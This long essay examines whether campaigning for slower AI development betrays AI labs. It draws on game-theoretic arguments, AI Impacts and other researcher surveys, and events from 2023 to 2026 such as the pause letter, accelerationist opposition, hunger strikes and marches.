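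The commenter who had argued for years against antagonising the industry had changed sides by the time lc's post appeared, and gave two reasons. First, the commenter now expected AGI around 2030, compared with an earlier median guess of about 2040, which leaves fewer years for friendly relations to be useful. Second, the commenter doubted the old assumption that a ban or slowdown would become easier to win as AGI came closer and alarming demonstrations alerted people to the danger. If waiting doesn't make the campaign easier, there is less reason to delay it to preserve friendships.

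## The reply that asking for caution is not defection, and what AI researchers want

Grace had spent months arguing with people about slowing AI before she published her essay in December 2022. She had no strong view on whether anybody should try it, though she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". She was much surer that it was neither natural nor reasonable to see calls for slower AI as defection. Her reply combines several arguments, some much better than others.

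### Do capabilities researchers gain from caution?

Capabilities researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI might. Grace concluded that pushing for caution is cooperative because it helps these researchers get what they want.

But AI researchers may not see a need for caution. One commenter on Grace's LessWrong essay argued that she was claiming more support than she had. The researchers who answered her own surveys thought big gains from AI were much more likely than disaster, and the commenter's impression was that most found the danger too speculative to outweigh those gains. Most AI companies were spending almost nothing on safety, and a company that won't spend a tiny share of its profits on it is very unlikely to give those profits up. The commenter thought labs would much more readily agree to open their models to safety testing, or to fund research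 that could show whether the danger was real.

Another commenter explained how people can fear superintelligence and still want to make each advance toward it. Grace had compared building dangerous AI to eating sand, which people avoid without needing a treaty. But the commenter argued that researchers rarely choose whether to build a superintelligence. They usually choose whether to build a system 1% better than the best existing one, and the result is usually good, such as prettier artwork or more accurate predictions of protein structure. Because nobody knows which advance would be fatal, a researcher could share Grace's fear and still find every actual request to stop premature.

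Grace's argument is also much stronger for slowdowns that apply to everybody. In Grace's arms race, a rule that stops both players from building gives each a payoff of 0 instead of −1, while a rule that stops only Player 1 gives that player −10. Similarly, a researcher at OpenAI might welcome a law that covers every lab but resent a picket outside OpenAI.

### Who defects in a race to build AI?

Grace doubted that the arms race was the right model anyway, because it leaves out the possibility that building AI destroys everything. She added a rule: if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose all they have, which is ten units each. Otherwise the game goes on as before. These are the expected payoffs, with Player 1's first:

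| | Player 2 does not build | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If Player 2 holds back, Player 1 now does better by holding back too (0 against −1). If Player 2 builds, Player 1 does better by building (−6 against −10). This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since neither player gains by breaking a mutual halt. Each will hold back if confident that the other will too.

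The result depends on the chance of destruction, $p$. A player who builds alone gets 9 if the world survives and −11 if it doesn't, or $9 - 20p$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is below 45%. Against a rival who is building, a player gets $-1 - 10p$ by building too and −10 by holding back, so building is better until $p$ reaches 90%. Below 45% the game is the old arms race, between 45% and 90% each player wants to match the other, and above 90% neither wants to build.

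Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, and that human extinction is much more than ten times as bad as the cost of developing AI. If each player loses 1,000 units from destruction, the first threshold falls from 45% to just under 1%, while the second stays at 90%. A player who thought there was a 5% chance of doom would then want to hold back, provided the other player did.

The players in these games are the people building AI. Grace wrote that if any move deserved to be called defection, it was probably building machines that will plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while it happens.

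The alliance between safety researchers and labs may not be a prisoner's dilemma. It would be one only if both sides preferred the alliance to open hostility and both were tempted to cheat, and neither condition is certain. A lab may have no temptation to cut off its safety team if the team's work improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT. And a safety researcher who thinks a campaign could avert a catastrophe might gladly give up access to the lab for it.

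Even if the payoffs fit, defection in this technical sense requires no bargain and isn't necessarily wrong. Two shops that undercut each other are both defecting, and their customers are better off. Similarly, if safety researchers and labs cooperate by keeping quiet about a danger to the public, the public would benefit from a defection.

### The right to take risks

Grace also argued that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so requiring them to move more cautiously doesn't violate their rights. She found it odd to call the existing arrangement cooperation when the safety side was afraid to state its real interests while the capabilities side went ahead and built dangerous AI. She thought this might reflect who had the power, but that if so, the weaker side does nothing dishonourable by using what power it has.

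It is hard to disagree if the danger is large, but societies accept some small risks. They let drivers endanger pedestrians because the risk is small and pedestrians benefit from roads too. Many capabilities researchers probably think of their own work this way. Grace conceded that the matter would be more complicated if the builders were confident that AI was safe and she merely disagreed. But surveys suggested that the median AI researcher saw a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction, and she asked how confident any responsible person could then be in their own judgment. That is a fair question for the head of a lab, but less fair to someone who makes speech recognition more accurate, because the surveys asked about AI as a whole and not about each respondent's project.

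The argument also doesn't rule out that calling for slower AI breaks a promise. People can promise not to interfere with something others have no right to do, so it matters what safety researchers have promised.

### What friends, guests and employees owe

A stranger who calls for slower AI owes the labs little beyond honesty. Safety researchers may owe more, because accepting a job, early access to models or a friend's confidence creates duties. One way to test whether calling for a slowdown breaches those duties is to ask whether the same act would be wrong if someone did it for another cause.

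Suppose a capabilities researcher tells a friend over dinner about an unreleased model, and the friend repeats it in an article calling for a pause. The friend has betrayed a confidence, just as they would have by telling an investor. Calling for a pause using only public information would not have betrayed anyone.

Access usually comes with terms. A researcher who agreed to show a lab their results before publishing them has to do so, but hasn't agreed to approve of the lab's release schedule. If the lab wants silence about speed in return for access, it can ask for that, and the researcher can refuse. The published terms of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI included no such condition.

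A job creates stronger duties. Employees owe their employer honest work, so they can't secretly drag out projects. They can argue for a slower schedule in meetings, and can surely vote for a law their employer dislikes. Campaigning publicly against the company while drawing its salary is harder to defend, though resigning first removes most of the difficulty. Taking a safety job mainly to gather material for a campaign is worst, because it deceives colleagues from the first day.

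Working closely with a lab can also create a duty to speak. A safety researcher who has seen a model behave dangerously in private tests has more reason than a stranger to warn people, because the researcher knows something the public doesn't. If the lab has been generous, the researcher may owe it a fair description of what happened and a chance to respond first. The researcher owes it nothing more out of gratitude when the danger falls on people who never received its favours.

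An advocate who leaks, lies or breaks an agreement therefore does commit a breach. Calling for a slowdown is itself a breach only if the advocate promised not to do so, and Alexander pointed to no such promise.

### Fear of punishment, and the word "betrayal"

Grace suspected that people who said "we shouldn't defect" often meant "we might get punished". A threat of retaliation is a reason to be careful but not to feel ashamed. For example, an engineer who reports a cracked bridge isn't betraying the bridge company, even if they expect to lose their job for it.

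Even if asking for caution isn't defection, the threat is the same, because a lab that cuts off a safety team does as much damage when its leaders are just annoyed as when they feel betrayed. Here Grace answers the breach claim but not the trust claim.

Grace also worried that safety researchers who describe advocacy as betrayal may lead capabilities researchers to see it that way. If someone calls every evening with friends "cheating on my partner", the partner may reasonably feel hurt, even though the evenings are innocent. She offered no evidence that capabilities researchers paid attention to the safety community's vocabulary. People who dislike a proposed law will probably notice it whatever its supporters call themselves, but there is no downside to avoiding the word "betrayal".

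### Advocates who never joined the alliance

When people said that "we" would harm "our" relationships by asking for regulation, Grace asked who "we" were. Many people outside the safety community have a stake in what happens, and they could campaign even if it would be a betrayal for safety researchers to do so. She made the same point about countries. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied. She found dealing with them a lot like dealing with researchers in America.

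This is a very good argument against the breach claim, since nobody can betray an alliance they never joined. The one exception is that a safety researcher who has promised not to campaign breaks that promise by paying or coaching an outsider to do it.

The practical problem is that outsiders have their own aims. One commenter pointed out that campaigners for privacy and digital democracy already opposed the direction of AI and didn't need to hear about extinction. Another replied that a movement that considers AI catastrophe nonsense will ask for privacy rules, but won't ask governments to stop companies from using $10 billion worth of chips on a model instead of $10 million. Someone who had been active in the privacy movement in the 1990s said it had failed to stop large companies and governments from collecting everybody's data, but had done better at limiting what they may do with it.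 On that record, privacy campaigners seem more likely to win rules about how companies use AI than about how fast they develop it.

Other outsiders might share the fear of catastrophe. A commenter who had left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for academia said that ordinary people grasped the danger easily, but that working with them had felt "fraught to even suggest" on LessWrong. Another commenter called this criticism unfair because the whole field of AI governance assumes outsiders can recognise the risk.

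### A shortage of time or a shortage of ideas?

Labs may also need good ideas for making AI safer more than they need time to apply them. One commenter had come to think that progress depends less on resources than people assume, because a few people often make the important advances and a lot of extra money can lead to more fake work. If safety research is like this, a slowdown might leave labs waiting for ideas that nobody has had. Another commenter tentatively guessed that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would switch from building bigger models to finding better algorithms.

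Reinforcement learning from human feedback partly supports the shortage-of-ideas view. OpenAI adopted it cheaply, and nobody had to slow down. But more than four years passed between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT becoming the default. Good ideas also take time, which a slowdown provides. If labs also had to meet safety conditions before going further, they would have a strong commercial reason to pay for the missing ideas.

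### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace leads AI Impacts, which has collected much of the evidence on her claim that many researchers share the fear. Since 2016, it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. The table gives the year AI Impacts asked the questions, the median answer about catastrophe, and the year by which respondents thought it 50% likely that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

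| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The figures in the third column come from differently worded questions. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first two are for a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts noted that another team had got 2% from a similar question. The later figures are for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered that question, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, far above the median.

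In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and the commenter who accused her of overclaiming could therefore both cite the same people.

AI Impacts conducted the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at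 least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Opinion also varies widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more.

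A bigger problem is that researchers who answer the survey may differ from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted that only 15% of the people invited in 2023 had responded, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of an alarmist bias. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for such bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 results, and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can check the opinions of people who didn't reply.

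Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event on extinction risk from AI. Before the event began, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the extinction question was 50.5%. AI Impacts invites people from a list of authors, which should make its sample much less skewed than an audience that came to hear about extinction.

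AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different complaint, that the result depends on one oddly worded question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The worry persists across all four wordings, though comparing them can't correct for who replied.

### How fast do researchers want AI to go?

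In 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts also asked which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% chose slower progress, about 35% chose faster, and 27% chose the current rate. Three times as many respondents wanted *much* faster progress (15.6%) as wanted much slower. The 2024 answers were similar, with 34% for slower, 34% for faster and 29% for the current rate, although support for much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%.

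These answers weaken Grace's argument that caution gives researchers what they want. In 2024 about half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only a third wanted slower progress. If similar people answered both questions, at least a third of those who saw that much risk did not choose slower progress. They may have thought that AI would save more lives than it endangered, or that slowing down would make things worse.

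Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, over twice the share who wanted slower progress. A campaigner who asks labs to spend more on safety is probably asking for something the labs' researchers already support.

### Other surveys from 2025 and 2026

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They thought it treated researchers as having privileged access to the future and hid how uncertain and varied their opinions were. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a different survey, which included an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits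 matched or outweighed its risks.

This contradicts the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about a harm they consider nearly certain. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately, which made up another 4%. Their sample has the same weakness as Grace's. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

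In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them much more optimistic about the technology than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Many researchers seem to want safer AI and more rules without necessarily wanting slower progress.

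Some newer polls found more support for slowing down, though they are weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. Even with a random sample of this size, the true figure could easily be 30% or 50%. A month later Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of those questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. The two articles may describe the same poll, since Sandle's figure includes people who want a complete stop, which could explain why it is higher. Both figures also concern the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked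 about AI progress in general, and someone could want faster progress in medical AI but a halt to the largest new models.

Two other 2026 surveys asked a wider range of experts about AI's dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from around the world. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that these experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60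 to 80%, others considered it low, and some thought too little was known to give a number.

### Lab staff, and consent to being slowed

The friendships that Alexander wanted to protect were mostly with people at labs, but the surveys mostly reached people who worked elsewhere. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts thought its 2024 sample probably under-represented staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies had been publishing less in the venues it used to find researchers to survey.

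Lab staff could be more or less worried about AI than academics. They see new models first and may be more impressed by them, which could make them more afraid. But people who expect AI to end badly may be less willing to take a job building it, and lab employees may own shares in their company. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some at labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI could improve itself at explosive speed. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were leading researchers, not a random sample, and people who believe in a danger don't necessarily want to slow down. Some lab employees did sign a letter about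 slowing AI in 2026.

Even a survey of every researcher at every lab wouldn't settle whether they consented to a slowdown. AI Impacts asked what global pace would make people most optimistic, so a researcher could answer "slower" while hoping that other labs would slow down. Another might accept an international agreement but not a national law, or a law but not a campaign to embarrass their employer. And the third of respondents who prefer slower progress can't consent on behalf of the third who want it faster.

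But an advocate who has broken no promise doesn't need the researchers' consent. Food inspectors don't ask restaurants for permission, and nobody accuses them of betraying the cooks. The surveys are more relevant to trust. They suggest that the researchers who hear a call for slower AI will include some who already agree and about as many who would rather speed up.

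## Public calls for a pause since 2023 and their effect on trust

In 2022, people debating whether a campaign for slower AI would make AI labs lose trust in safety researchers had almost no such campaigns to learn from. One began in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The Future of Life Institute's letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose it if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

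In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which did not think it was attacking the labs, said it believed that lab leaders would like a pause themselves but might feel pressure from competitors, which a joint commitment would relieve. This applies Grace's arms race argument, since no lab would lose ground to the others by following a rule that binds them all.

The letter's tone was less friendly. It called the competition between labs an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It also quoted OpenAI's remark that labs might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and agree on limits to the growth of computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." Somebody at OpenAI could take this as an invitation to keep the company's word or as an attempt to use its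 words against it.

The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and 31,810 later on. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. It also includes three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna (who helped found the institute), Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. The DeepMind signatories make it harder to describe the letter as outsiders betraying their friends at the labs, because they worked at a lab themselves.

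Some signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter were fake. Commenters on LessWrong noticed that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed but had not signed. The institute explained that the letter had leaked before its release date and that people had maliciously added names. This was a bad start for the campaign, because it needed the trust of capabilities researchers and LeCun was one of the most famous of them.

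Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google at first said little about the letter, while other people criticised it for quite different reasons, such as exaggerating what AI could do. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported that Google's Sundar Pichai would not commit to a pause. Altman's criticism sounded collegial; he complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

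No lab paused. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On 29 March, while the letter was in the news, TIME published a far more drastic proposal, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter, but he hadn't signed because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

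One reader who described themselves as more or less outside AI safety responded to an article by posting in *bruce's Shortform*, "wow, is this representative of AI safety folks?" The reader had also heard that the article made others think of terrorists.

On LessWrong, a defender of Yudkowsky complained that people heard a call to bomb data centres unilaterally, when he meant an international treaty that its members would enforce, as with nuclear and biological weapons. A critic replied that countries rarely go to war over arms treaties. Another commenter warned that if a nuclear war started over alignment, people would think even worse of "alignment" than they do of "eugenics".

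The same discussion contains one of the few direct descriptions of how capabilities researchers felt. A commenter who spent time on machine learning forums wrote that many people there "truly hate" anything associated with Yudkowsky, his institute or LessWrong. The commenter thought this was partly a natural reaction to hearing that your life's work could kill everyone, made worse because some of these people had looked into the technical arguments and decided that Yudkowsky didn't know what he was talking about. Someone else replied that 99% of hatred on the internet is performative and that the same people would be much more civil at a conference. Either way, the article can't have caused all of the hostility, since the rift the commenter described went back years.

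### The extinction statement and OpenAI's new team

Two months after the letter, the heads of the labs signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei, none of whom had supported the pause. In July OpenAI announced a large new alignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year.

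This is not what the most worried people had predicted in 2022.

| Prediction in 2022 | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Byrnes: a push for regulation to slow AI would fail, and AI researchers would come to see safety people as enemies | No government imposed the pause. Some researchers were hostile, but lab heads publicly endorsed the fear of extinction. |
| Alexander: labs that felt attacked might stop funding safety teams and giving them access | OpenAI announced a bigger safety team. |
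| Alexander: shame would slow the careful labs and let worse ones take the lead | No lab paused, so nobody could find out. |

Later events do not show that the letter did no harm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn the attention of governments and the press, which gave lab leaders reasons to talk about danger regardless of what campaigners did. OpenAI also needed time to plan its alignment team and may have begun before the letter. The May statement was easy to sign because it contained no demands on the labs, and Fortune noted that it left out the contentious pause.

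The lab heads' signatures on the May statement are only weak evidence that the letter didn't hurt relations with the labs. Suppose somebody initially thinks it equally likely that the letter did or didn't hurt them. They give lab heads an 80% chance of signing the statement if the letter did no harm and a 60% chance if it did, because signing was easy in both cases. After seeing the signatures, they should put the chance of no harm at $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)$, or 57%, up from 50%.

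The events of 2023 are evidence against the idea that any public call for a pause would make labs immediately cut off their safety researchers. But they provide little evidence about any loss of trust among ordinary capabilities researchers, students, donors and politicians, or about losses that took longer to appear.

### The accelerationists

The loudest hostility came from accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the names for what he considered a decades-long campaign against technology.

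Andreessen's claim that delaying AI kills people is a much more serious charge than betraying friends, but his manifesto is weak evidence that the letter reduced trust in safety researchers. Andreessen had never belonged to the alliance that Alexander wanted to protect, and the effective accelerationism movement had already formed on Twitter in 2022, before the letter. His list of enemies also included "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", which are ordinary jobs inside technology companies, so he would have criticized safety researchers even if they had kept quiet about the speed of AI. The manifesto may still have done some damage by giving capabilities researchers who were tired of lectures a rival movement that praised them as heroes.

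By 2026, accelerationists were treating an AI lab as an opponent too. Anthropic told investors in November that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that many prominent accelerationists then published a statement accusing the company of being disingenuous about safety.

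### A donor who thought "AI safety" meant "stop AI"

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, described what may be the most expensive loss, a potential donor he had spoken to the year before. The person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the world's charitable spending on AI safety. MacAskill tried to persuade them to start giving, but the conversation was "a total misfire". The person took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", was sure that this would never happen, and was annoyed at hearing what they considered a dumb idea again. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was a big factor.

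If the guess is right, one magazine article may have cost safety research an enormous amount of money. The 2022 estimates of the trade-off would have missed this loss because they concerned relations with labs, not donors. But MacAskill's story is one side of a private conversation with an unnamed donor, and only the donor knows where the misunderstanding came from. It could have come from the Future of Life Institute's letter or from newspaper headlines instead.

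MacAskill told the story while explaining why he disliked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt. He worried that such absolute demands would lead people to ignore easier ways of reducing the risk, or to give up. Even so, he was "pretty agnostic" about whether the book's message was good for the world overall. One reader replied that a donor who thinks stopping AI is a dumb idea probably doesn't take the risk seriously. That seems unfair, because people can be terrified of a risk and still not want to fund a plan they expect to fail.

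### Richard Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, warned in 2023 about losses that would not appear in any company announcement. In a forum debate on pausing AI, he described two futures for the safety community and acknowledged that both were caricatures.

In the first scenario, safety researchers know more than anyone else about the newest models. Talented young researchers come to their hackathons because they're the best place to talk about AI with other enthusiasts, and they absorb the main ideas about alignment there. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to make it work.

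In the second future, the safety community turns into something like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most capable researchers. Its members care more about making a big statement than about policy details, so the rules they win are full of loopholes. They also obstruct useful alignment research because it might speed up AI or make companies look good, much as some environmentalists block nuclear power. Ngo thought that campaigning for a pause risked pushing the community towards this future.

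Ngo's evidence was a few anecdotes from people around him. Someone in AI safety circles had told a friend of his who did machine learning that they were "worse than Hitler". He also knew of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He thought that safety people who don't use the latest AI would understand it poorly, like computer hackers who boycott computers.

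One commenter said the story could be reversed. In this version, the friendly community makes steady technical progress, but too slowly, and draws more clever people into building AI. The campaigning community forms broad coalitions, gets laws passed and moves hundreds of billions of dollars, as environmentalists have done for clean energy. Ngo replied that he was concerned with how campaigning affects campaigners' minds as well as with its results, and that money speeds up alignment research less easily than solar power. Another commenter called the choice false, since safety researchers can agree or disagree with activists on the merits of each claim.

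Ngo himself wanted AI to go more slowly. He asked advocates to think about the culture they were creating, but didn't want them to stop. He seems right to ask this, because comparing a capabilities researcher to Hitler could plausibly end a friendship and does nothing for a campaign to test models before release. The harder problem is that a movement open to the public can't choose everyone who speaks for it.

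### Subpoenas and political money

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several non-profits that had criticised it, which looked more like the retaliation people had feared. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk, who was suing the company over its plan to restructure, was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

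The subpoenas surely damaged trust between OpenAI and the people who received them. But they are poor evidence about slowdown advocacy, because Encode had been arguing about OpenAI's restructuring and a California transparency law, neither of which would have paused AI development. They suggest that a lab can treat even critics with modest demands as opponents once a lot of money or a lawsuit is involved. If so, avoiding the word "pause" gives safety advocates little protection. Achiam's objection also shows that a company's staff can disagree with its legal tactics.

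In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation they considered excessive. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whom *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had thanked in 2016 for helpful discussions. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

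This opposition comes from within the industry and is much better funded than any the safety movement faced in 2022. But investors would probably have fought costly rules even if nobody had written a letter about pausing AI, as investors do in most industries. The labs also didn't all side with the investors. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival political group that supports AI safeguards.

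### Marches and hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had also fasted over climate change, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to stop the race to build more general AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, and neither company responded to the protests.

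Trazzi then turned to marches. In March 2026 nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and on to xAI, Musk's AI company. On 11 July about 400 people, some of whom worked in AI, gathered outside OpenAI. They then went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The organisers' single demand was that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same (Financial Express, 2026, *'Stop AI Race'*).

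The condition makes this a very cooperative demand. In an arms race where each player wants to match the other, both need a promise to hold back if everyone else does. A lab that makes this promise gives up nothing unless its rivals agree. When an interviewer asked Hassabis in January about a collective pause, he replied "I think so", and other lab leaders called for pacing later in the year.

The marches themselves sounded less cooperative. At the July march, Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Dario Amodei. Some placards carried slogans such as "AI is a weapon of mass destruction", and other protesters had come about rents, jobs or the environment. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* described the March protest as a call for a complete stop to AI development, though Trazzi said he wanted each lab to pause only if the others did.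 A capabilities researcher who read the article would have thought the protesters wanted something much more threatening.

A second hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company went public. A protester using the name Elliot Callender wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Davis reported that Callender also wanted every Anthropic product to carry a message headed "AI might kill everyone". Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the strike had to last more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with Callender around empty plates on Thanksgiving.

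Anthropic did not immediately comment, but that is little evidence of what the staff who walked past the hunger striker every morning thought. Some may have felt accused, and others may have been moved, especially those who already worried about their own work. AI workers attended the July march, which suggests that some people in the industry did not take such protests as a personal attack.

Most of the movement has used far milder methods than these. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) saw a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures.

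### Threats against lab staff

Hunger strikes and marches are lawful and put nobody at the labs in danger. Blocking a doorway can be a crime, but the people who do it usually intend to get arrested and hurt nobody. Morgan notes that Pause AI, one of the main campaign groups, doesn't allow civil resistance or direct action. Reichstadter helped found a separate group, Stop AI, for people who wanted to use those tactics.

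In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning of a threat from a man who had been active in Stop AI. It also advised them to take off their badges when they went outside. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had warned the police about the man after he assaulted one of its members.

Employees who have to hide where they work are unlikely to feel warmly toward anyone even loosely connected with the threat. That harm is serious, but it comes from a threat of violence rather than from the request for a pause. An advocate who keeps to letters, votes and marches doesn't wrong capabilities researchers when someone else threatens them. Advocates do have practical reasons to reject violence quickly and without qualification, as Stop AI did, because frightened people may not distinguish between groups.

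### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps or hurts the moderates. It might make them look reasonable by comparison (a contrast effect), in which case hunger strikers would help moderate safety researchers. Or it might make the whole movement look unreasonable through guilt by association, and MacAskill's donor is a possible example.

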